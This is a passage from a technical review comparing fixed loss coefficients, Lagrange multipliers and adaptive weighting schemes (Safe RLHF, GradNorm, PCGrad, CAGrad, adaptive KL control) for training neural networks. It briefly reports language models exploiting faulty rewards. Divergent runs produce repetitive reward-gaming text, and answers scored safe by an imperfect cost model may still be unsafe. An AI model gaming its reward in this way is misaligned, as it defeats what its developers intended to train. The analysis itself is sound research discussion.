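| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% | 100.00% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% | 99.99% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% | 99.99% |

The search took seven runs, whereas a constrained method solved the same problem in one run in earlier work that the paper cites. The paper also says that the network with 25.3% active weights performed worse because it was so small. The table doesn't support this, since that network's training accuracy is almost the same as the final network's. A developer who only needed to meet the limit could have stopped after the second run. The task is probably too easy to show how an overly strict coefficient harms performance.

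Their second experiment shows this drawback. A linear model had to separate two classes of 200 points each while giving class 0 an average probability of at least 70%. Since only half the points belong to class 0, the model has to make some errors to meet the requirement. They tried the same 20 numbers first as fixed coefficients and then as step sizes for a multiplier. The table shows six of them.

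| Value | Fixed coefficient: average probability | Fixed coefficient: accuracy | Multiplier step size: average probability | Multiplier step size: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.0% | 99.75% | 59.6% | 96.25% |
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 99.75% | 70.0% | 84.25% |
| 1 | 54.2% | 99.50% | 70.0% | 84.25% |
| 2.15 | 75.0% | 74.00% | 70.0% | 84.25% |
| 10 | 95.0% | 50.00% | 70.0% | 84.25% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 50.00% | 70.0% | 84.25% |

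No fixed coefficient came within a percentage point of the target, while 15 of the 20 multiplier step sizes did. With the five smallest step sizes, including zero, the multiplier didn't grow enough in time. The successful multipliers all ended at about 1.83, between two of the coefficients tested, and Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might find a coefficient that works. Because the plain multiplier update converged here, fixing the coefficient at 1.83 would probably work too. The experiment is therefore evidence that fixed coefficients are hard to tune, but it doesn't show that they can't reach the solution.

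A multiplier adds little computation to each run. In timing tests, it increased training time by 5.2% for the probability constraint and 1.6% for the sparsity constraint.

The accountability argument for constraints doesn't depend on experiments. If a classifier must treat two groups equally, a developer can relax that requirement by lowering the coefficient on the fairness gap, and the change looks like ordinary tuning if only accuracy is reported. With a constraint, the developer would have to change the stated limit to do the same. A team that trains with a fixed coefficient could also publish a limit and test the finished model against it, so much of this benefit comes from stating and checking the limit rather than from the training method.

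### Safety training for language models

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to language models. A model that refuses every question is harmless but unhelpful, so they asked people to judge helpfulness and harm separately. They used these judgements to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model that gives harmful answers positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. They then trained the language model to maximise reward while a multiplier kept the average cost below a limit.

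They compared the multiplier with seven fixed coefficients between 0.01 and 100, using GPT-4 to judge the answers. Coefficients of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one goal at the expense of the other. Coefficients of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the multiplier did better still. In theory, some fixed coefficient should do about as well, because average reward and average cost are both linear in the policy's probabilities. The multiplier probably did better because it adjusted the coefficient during training, or because the best fixed coefficient lay between the values tested.

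After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the test questions fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Each round also used new human judgements, and the later rounds added questions that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers, so the drop can't be attributed to the multiplier alone.

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to meet the limit, but this was too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they constrained the average. The average can meet the limit even when some answers fail badly. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of zero. The constraint also applies to the cost model's scores, which can be wrong, so unsafe answers can still meet the limit. The model correctly classified 95.6% of answers as safe or unsafe in the first round, but only about 85% in the next two.

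Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, found that the cost model reacted to keywords. For example, it rated as unsafe an answer that told a novelist to call a locksmith because picking a lock without tools isn't realistic. They trained a new cost model on direct labels of safe and unsafe answers, and replaced the multiplier with a hinge penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, their theorem guarantees that a coefficient of 100 keeps the average cost within 0.01 of the limit. In practice they used a moderate coefficient, which gives a weaker guarantee. Their constraint also applies to the average rather than to each answer. People preferred their model's answers in about 60% of comparisons, but this result reflects both the new cost model and the new penalty.

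Other researchers have changed the constraint or where it applies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and adds a constraint that should hold with high probability. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends Safe RLHF to models that also process images. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's parameters unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text.

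### Objections to constraints

Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty is often better for a soft preference. For example, if less memory is always somewhat better but no particular amount is too much, a 2-gigabyte limit would reject a model that needs 2.01 gigabytes even if it were far more accurate. They also acknowledge that fixed coefficients are simple and often give acceptable results. They reply that multipliers work with the same training software, and that an acceptable trade-off isn't enough if the model has to meet a requirement.

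Constrained training can also be harder. Small batches give noisy estimates of how far the constraint is violated, so the multiplier fluctuates, and damping the fluctuations adds another setting to tune. Ramirez and colleagues respond that a penalised problem is just as noisy and non-convex. Their argument is only partly convincing, because a fixed coefficient doesn't add oscillations of its own. In the cosine example, training reliably converges with a fixed coefficient, though to the wrong answer, and may not converge with a plain multiplier.

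A limit may also be impossible to meet. Suppose a network can't work with fewer than 30% of its weights, but the limit is 25%. The violation never falls below 0.05, so the multiplier keeps growing until the task loss has almost no influence on training. A fixed coefficient would still give some compromise. Ramirez and colleagues see the growth as a useful warning, since a multiplier that never stops rising often means the model can't satisfy the constraint. But developers have to watch for it, and slow training can look similar at first.

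Finally, a model can stay within a limit when measured on its training data but exceed it on new data. Ramirez and colleagues reply that penalties have the same weakness, which is true but doesn't help a developer whose model has to comply after release. They call this an open problem that few methods address directly. For now, a developer can train with a stricter limit than the real one and check the finished model on data it hasn't seen.

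## Should a coefficient change during training?

A Lagrange multiplier changes during training until the model meets a stated limit. Developers also change coefficients without a stated limit, ramping a term up so that it doesn't disrupt early training, fading it out once training is stable, or rebalancing several losses. If a schedule ends at a fixed coefficient, the final objective is the same as if training had used that coefficient throughout. The result can still differ, because a network's loss usually has many minima and the path of training determines which one the network reaches.

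### Ramping a term up

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes how to train a classifier on labelled data from one source so that it also works on unlabelled data from another. A second network, the domain classifier, learns to predict which source each input came from, using the main network's features. A gradient reversal layer multiplies the domain classifier's gradient by −λ before it reaches the main network, which therefore learns features that hide the source. If λ is large from the start, training can remove useful information from the features before the main classifier has learned to use it. In the worst case, the features become identical for every input, which hides the source completely but makes classification impossible.

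The original method therefore raised λ along the curve

λ = 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1

where p is the fraction of training completed.

In the same period, developers of variational autoencoders adopted KL warm-up to prevent a different collapse. A variational autoencoder compresses each input into a random code and reconstructs the input from it. A KL term pulls every input's distribution of codes towards one common distribution. Early in training, the network hasn't learned to use the codes, so the quickest way to lower the loss is to give every input the same distribution, which leaves the codes with no information about the input. Warm-up raises the KL coefficient from 0 to 1, so the network can learn to use the codes before the KL term reaches full strength. If the loss at a coefficient of 1 is still lowest when the codes are unused, warm-up only delays the collapse.

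Ramps are still used, but their shapes vary. *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering* (2019) leaves its adversarial term out for a set number of steps, then raises the term's coefficient linearly to a constant. This adds two settings to tune, the delay and the length of the ramp. *Transfer Learning from One Cancer to Another via Deep Learning Domain Adaptation* (2026) tried the original curve, a constant and several other schedules before choosing λ = p².

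| Training completed | Original curve | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 25% | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The original curve is close to its final value for half the run. The quadratic curve protects early training for longer, but it reaches its final value only at the end, so the network gets very little training on the final objective.

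### Fading a term out

A term whose coefficient ends at zero does not affect the final result if the target has a single minimum and training continues for long enough after the term is gone. With the target (x − 1)², for example, x returns to 1 once the penalty on x² is removed.

Fading out an auxiliary term doesn't always remove its effect on the result. The target (x² − 1)² − 0.2x has two minima, the better one at x = 1.02, where the loss is −0.20, and the other at x = −0.97, where the loss is 0.20. Between them is a hill at x = −0.05, where the loss is about 1. Suppose a developer adds c(x + 1)², which pulls x towards −1, and later fades it out. When c is above 0.57, the right-hand minimum doesn't exist, so every run moves to the left-hand one. The right-hand minimum reappears as c falls, and below about c = 0.1 it has the lower total loss, but by then x is in the left basin and gradient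 descent can't climb the hill.

The table shows where runs end if they all start at x = 0, take small steps and change c slowly.

| Coefficient c | Final x | Target loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 throughout | 1.02 | −0.20 |
| Falls from 1 to 0 | −0.97 | 0.20 |
| Falls from 0.05 to 0 | 1.02 | −0.20 |
| 0.3 throughout | −0.98 | 0.20 |
| Rises from 0 to 0.3 | 0.86 | −0.10 |

The first three runs end with the same objective, but the added term sends one of them to the worse minimum. The last two also end with the same objective but in different basins, so ramping a term up can change the result too. With c = 1 and a step size of 0.01, a run that starts at x = 1, close to the best point, crosses into the left basin after only about 65 steps.

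A fading term can also help. If the developer had added c(x − 1)² instead, every run with a large enough starting coefficient would have reached the better minimum. In a real network, developers rarely know which basin is better. They can't tell from the finished run either, because the gradient is zero at both minima. A practical test is to repeat the run with different starting coefficients and compare the target losses. Annealing an entropy term in a two-player zero-sum game avoids the problem, because each regularised game has only one equilibrium.

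A term can be faded out if it only helps a network through early training, but it may have to stay if it counteracts a continuing pressure. Fuchs and colleagues used an adversarial term to train a network to hide a misleading cue about block towers, but the information stayed in the network. If they had faded the term out and kept training on the same easy towers, the network could have started to rely on the cue again, since the cue was always right on those images.

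### Rebalancing with GradNorm

In multi-task learning, one network learns several tasks and minimises a weighted sum of their losses. Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, adjust the weights so that the tasks learn at similar rates. All the weights start at 1, and each training step works as follows:

1. Measure the size (norm) of each weighted loss's gradient, usually in the last layer that the tasks share.
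2. Divide each loss by its starting value, then divide the result by the average across tasks. This ratio, r, is above 1 for tasks that are learning slowly.
3. Give each task a target norm, which is the average norm multiplied by r^α. The setting α controls how strongly the method favours slow tasks.
4. Move each weight so that its task's norm gets closer to the target.
5. Update the network on the weighted sum, and rescale the weights so that they add up to the number of tasks.

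For example, suppose two tasks have gradient norms of 10 and 1, and their losses have fallen to 50% and 80% of their starting values. With α = 1.5, the target norms are 3.7 and 7.5, so the first task's weight falls and the second's rises.

GradNorm changes the solution as well as the path to it. When two tasks share all their parameters, their weighted gradients cancel wherever the network settles, so the norms are equal there. For any positive α, the loss weights keep moving unless both losses have fallen by the same proportion. The solution therefore depends on the starting losses. If the two losses are x² and 9(x − 1)², their sum is smallest at x = 0.9. GradNorm settles near 0.67 if training starts at x = 2, and near 0.33 if it starts at x = −1.

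### Changing the gradients directly

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, leave the weights alone and change the gradients instead. They argue that training stalls when three conditions occur together: two tasks' gradients point in conflicting directions, one is much larger than the other, and the loss is sharply curved. Their method, PCGrad, removes the conflict. If the gradients g₁ and g₂ have a negative dot product, it replaces g₁ with

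g₁ − (g₁·g₂/‖g₂‖²) g₂

and changes g₂ in the same way, using the original g₁. Each new gradient is at right angles to the other task's original one. For example, (2, 0) and (−1, 1) become (1, 1) and (0, 1), so the combined step is along (1, 2) instead of (1, 1). Gradients that don't conflict stay the same.

PCGrad adds places where training can stop, because both projections are zero when two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Yu and colleagues prove that for two convex losses and a small enough step size, training reaches either the minimum of the summed loss or one of these points. They expect the noise in real gradients to keep them from being exactly opposite. An older method, the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), also stops wherever no small step would improve every task.

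*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces CAGrad, a method that avoids these extra stopping points. CAGrad chooses the step that maximises the smallest improvement across tasks, while staying within a distance of c‖g₀‖ from the average gradient g₀. When c is below 1, the step can't be zero unless g₀ is zero, so training still converges to a stationary point of the average loss. CAGrad therefore changes only the path, but if the loss has several minima, the new path may lead to a different one.

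The table compares the methods on the losses x² and 9(x − 1)², using exact gradients and very small steps.

| Method | Final x from x = 2 | Total loss | Final x from x = −1 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| GradNorm, α above 0 | 0.67 | 1.44 | 0.33 | 4.11 |
| PCGrad or MGDA | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| CAGrad, c below 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

PCGrad's worst case is a problem with one variable, because any two conflicting gradients are then exactly opposed. In a two-parameter example by Liu and colleagues, however, ordinary gradient descent on the plain sum got stuck from two of five starting points, jumping between the walls of a steep valley where one task's gradient dominated.

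### The adaptive KL controller

Ziegler and colleagues found that language models trained with the same KL coefficient, β, but different random seeds could end up at quite different distances from the original model. This made the runs hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL divergence and adjusted β after each batch:

e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

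β ← β(1 + 0.1e)

If the divergence is at least 20% above the target, β rises by 2% per update. At that rate, β doubles in about 35 updates and grows tenfold in about 116.

Training with a fixed β aims for the penalised optimum at that β, whereas the controller adjusts β to find the policy with the highest reward at a chosen divergence. A multiplier that enforces an upper limit on divergence also adjusts the penalty, but it falls to zero and stops there once the policy is inside the limit. The controller also lowers β when divergence is below the target, so that it can rise to meet it.

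An adaptive controller doesn't guarantee that a run stays near its target KL divergence. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), a PPO run with an adaptive controller and a starting coefficient of 0.05 gained reward at first, then lost it. The policy had moved so far from the original model that the KL term dominated the reward. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used adaptive control but still searched for a starting coefficient between 0.2 and 0.4, and discarded any run that ended with a KL divergence above 20. Runs with larger divergences tended to produce repetitive text that exploited the reward.

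### Do moving weights beat fixed ones?

GradNorm's results suggest that finding good loss weights matters more than changing them during training. Chen and colleagues averaged the loss weights over a GradNorm run, then trained a new network with the weights fixed at those averages. The table shows the errors on a large set of indoor images.

| Network | Weights | Depth | Room keypoints | Surface normals |
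|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Equal | 0.697 | 7.80 | 0.172 |
| ResNet | Fixed averages | 0.695 | 7.63 | 0.156 |
| ResNet | GradNorm | 0.663 | 7.32 | 0.155 |
| VGG | Equal | 0.658 | 8.39 | 0.155 |
| VGG | Fixed averages | 0.638 | 7.69 | 0.137 |
| VGG | GradNorm | 0.629 | 7.73 | 0.139 |

On the VGG network, weights fixed at their GradNorm averages did slightly better than GradNorm itself on two of the three tasks. GradNorm's changing weights had a clearer advantage on the ResNet. GradNorm was also an efficient way to find the weights, since none of 100 networks trained with random fixed weights matched it in a shorter comparison.

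Two studies from 2022 questioned whether the specialised methods help at all. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues trained translation models from English into two languages at once. They varied the share of training examples from each language, which has the same effect as varying fixed weights, and plotted the trade-off between the two losses. GradNorm, PCGrad, MGDA and two other methods all produced points on the same curve. In most runs, the weights these methods set barely changed.

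For French and Romanian, the best test results came only from fixed shares of about 70% and 30%. The specialised methods ended up with nearly equal weights and did worse on test data. Calculating a separate gradient for each task also cut their training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. A model with four times as many layers ran at about that speed and improved the whole trade-off curve.

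Researchers often try only a few learning rates, such as 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Xin and colleagues found that shifting such a sparse grid changed the best result six to seven times as much as changing the random seed did. A new method can therefore appear better because its learning rate happened to fall closer to the best value, even if researchers repeat every run with several seeds.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, left the weight on each task's loss at 1 and tuned standard protections against overfitting, such as early stopping and a penalty on large parameters. None of the specialised methods they tested, which included PCGrad and MGDA but not GradNorm, consistently beat this plain sum of losses on image classification, street scenes or simulated robot control. Training on 50 robot tasks took about 15 hours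 with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad or MGDA.

Kurin and colleagues argue that the specialised methods act as regularisers. PCGrad and MGDA can stop before the training loss reaches its minimum, which reduces overfitting as early stopping does. This fits their results on a set of face images with 40 tasks, where the unregularised plain sum of the task losses quickly brought every training loss close to its minimum, so conflict between tasks was not the main obstacle there. Kurin and colleagues accept that the plain sum may do worse in settings they didn't test.

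Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) reply in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* that fixed weights can't reach every good trade-off. They prove this for linear networks whose shared layer has fewer units than there are tasks. Suppose three tasks share one unit, and each pair of targets has a correlation of −0.25. The network can explain 36% of the variation in each of the three targets, or 62.5% in two and none in the third. There are three lopsided networks of the second kind, one for each target left out, and their scores average 42% on every task. So for any set of weights, at least one of them scores higher than the balanced network. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the tasks no longer conflict and any positive weights work.

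The proof doesn't show that a particular method will find the balanced solution a developer wants. *Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning* (2025) points out that most existing methods give developers no control over the trade-off, which varies only with the starting point.

Recent work hasn't settled the question. *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (2025) took the weights from specialised methods and retrained with them fixed. The results were competitive, which supports Xin and colleagues, but could vary more between runs. *AutoScale* (2025) also uses fixed weights and tries to find good ones within a single run, because searching over many runs takes more compute than a specialised method. The strongest recent evidence for changing weights during training comes from language-model reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Optimize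 Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025), adjusting the reward weights from gradients gave better average trade-offs than fixed weights with two training algorithms. With a third algorithm, it improved conciseness and clarity.

Developers also differ in practice. *AHA* (2025), a system that finds highlights in video, uses fixed weights because they are stable and require little computation, and cites studies like those from 2022. *DeepMTL2R* (2026), a software library for ranking search results, includes 21 methods, some with fixed weights and others with weights that change during training. For most developers, a well-tuned fixed weighting is the baseline that a changing one must outperform.

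### What triggers the change

The simplest trigger is the number of elapsed steps, but a ramp timed this way can reach full strength before the network is ready if the run learns more slowly than expected. Schedules based on the fraction of training completed also depend on the planned length. After 20 epochs (passes through the data), the original domain-adversarial curve gives λ = 0.46 in a 200-epoch run but 0.96 in a 50-epoch run. Extending or shortening a run therefore changes the objective at every step as well as the amount of training.

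A coefficient adjusted according to the measured divergence responds to the model, but it can respond too slowly. Ziegler and colleagues' controller changes β by at most 2% per update. This prevents sudden jumps, but a policy that moves quickly can be far from the reference before β catches up. The target may also be higher than the task requires. Suppose the reference is right 30% of the time and the trained policy is always right, with a KL divergence of 1.2. If the target is 8, β keeps falling by 2% per update and is practically zero after 1,000 updates. The divergence also rises whether the policy is improving or exploiting a faulty reward, so the controller can't distinguish the two.

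The ratio of gradient norms can mislead because a large norm doesn't always mean a task has much to learn. If a task's true gradient is zero, but its estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 for each of a million parameters, the measured norm is about 100. Slow progress is just as ambiguous. In a test on face images, Chen and colleagues found that two tasks, detecting glasses and judging head pose, always settled on the most common answer and stopped improving. GradNorm tends to keep raising the weights of such tasks, which takes influence away from tasks that can still learn. Chen and colleagues suggest detecting stuck tasks during training and leaving them out of the weight updates.
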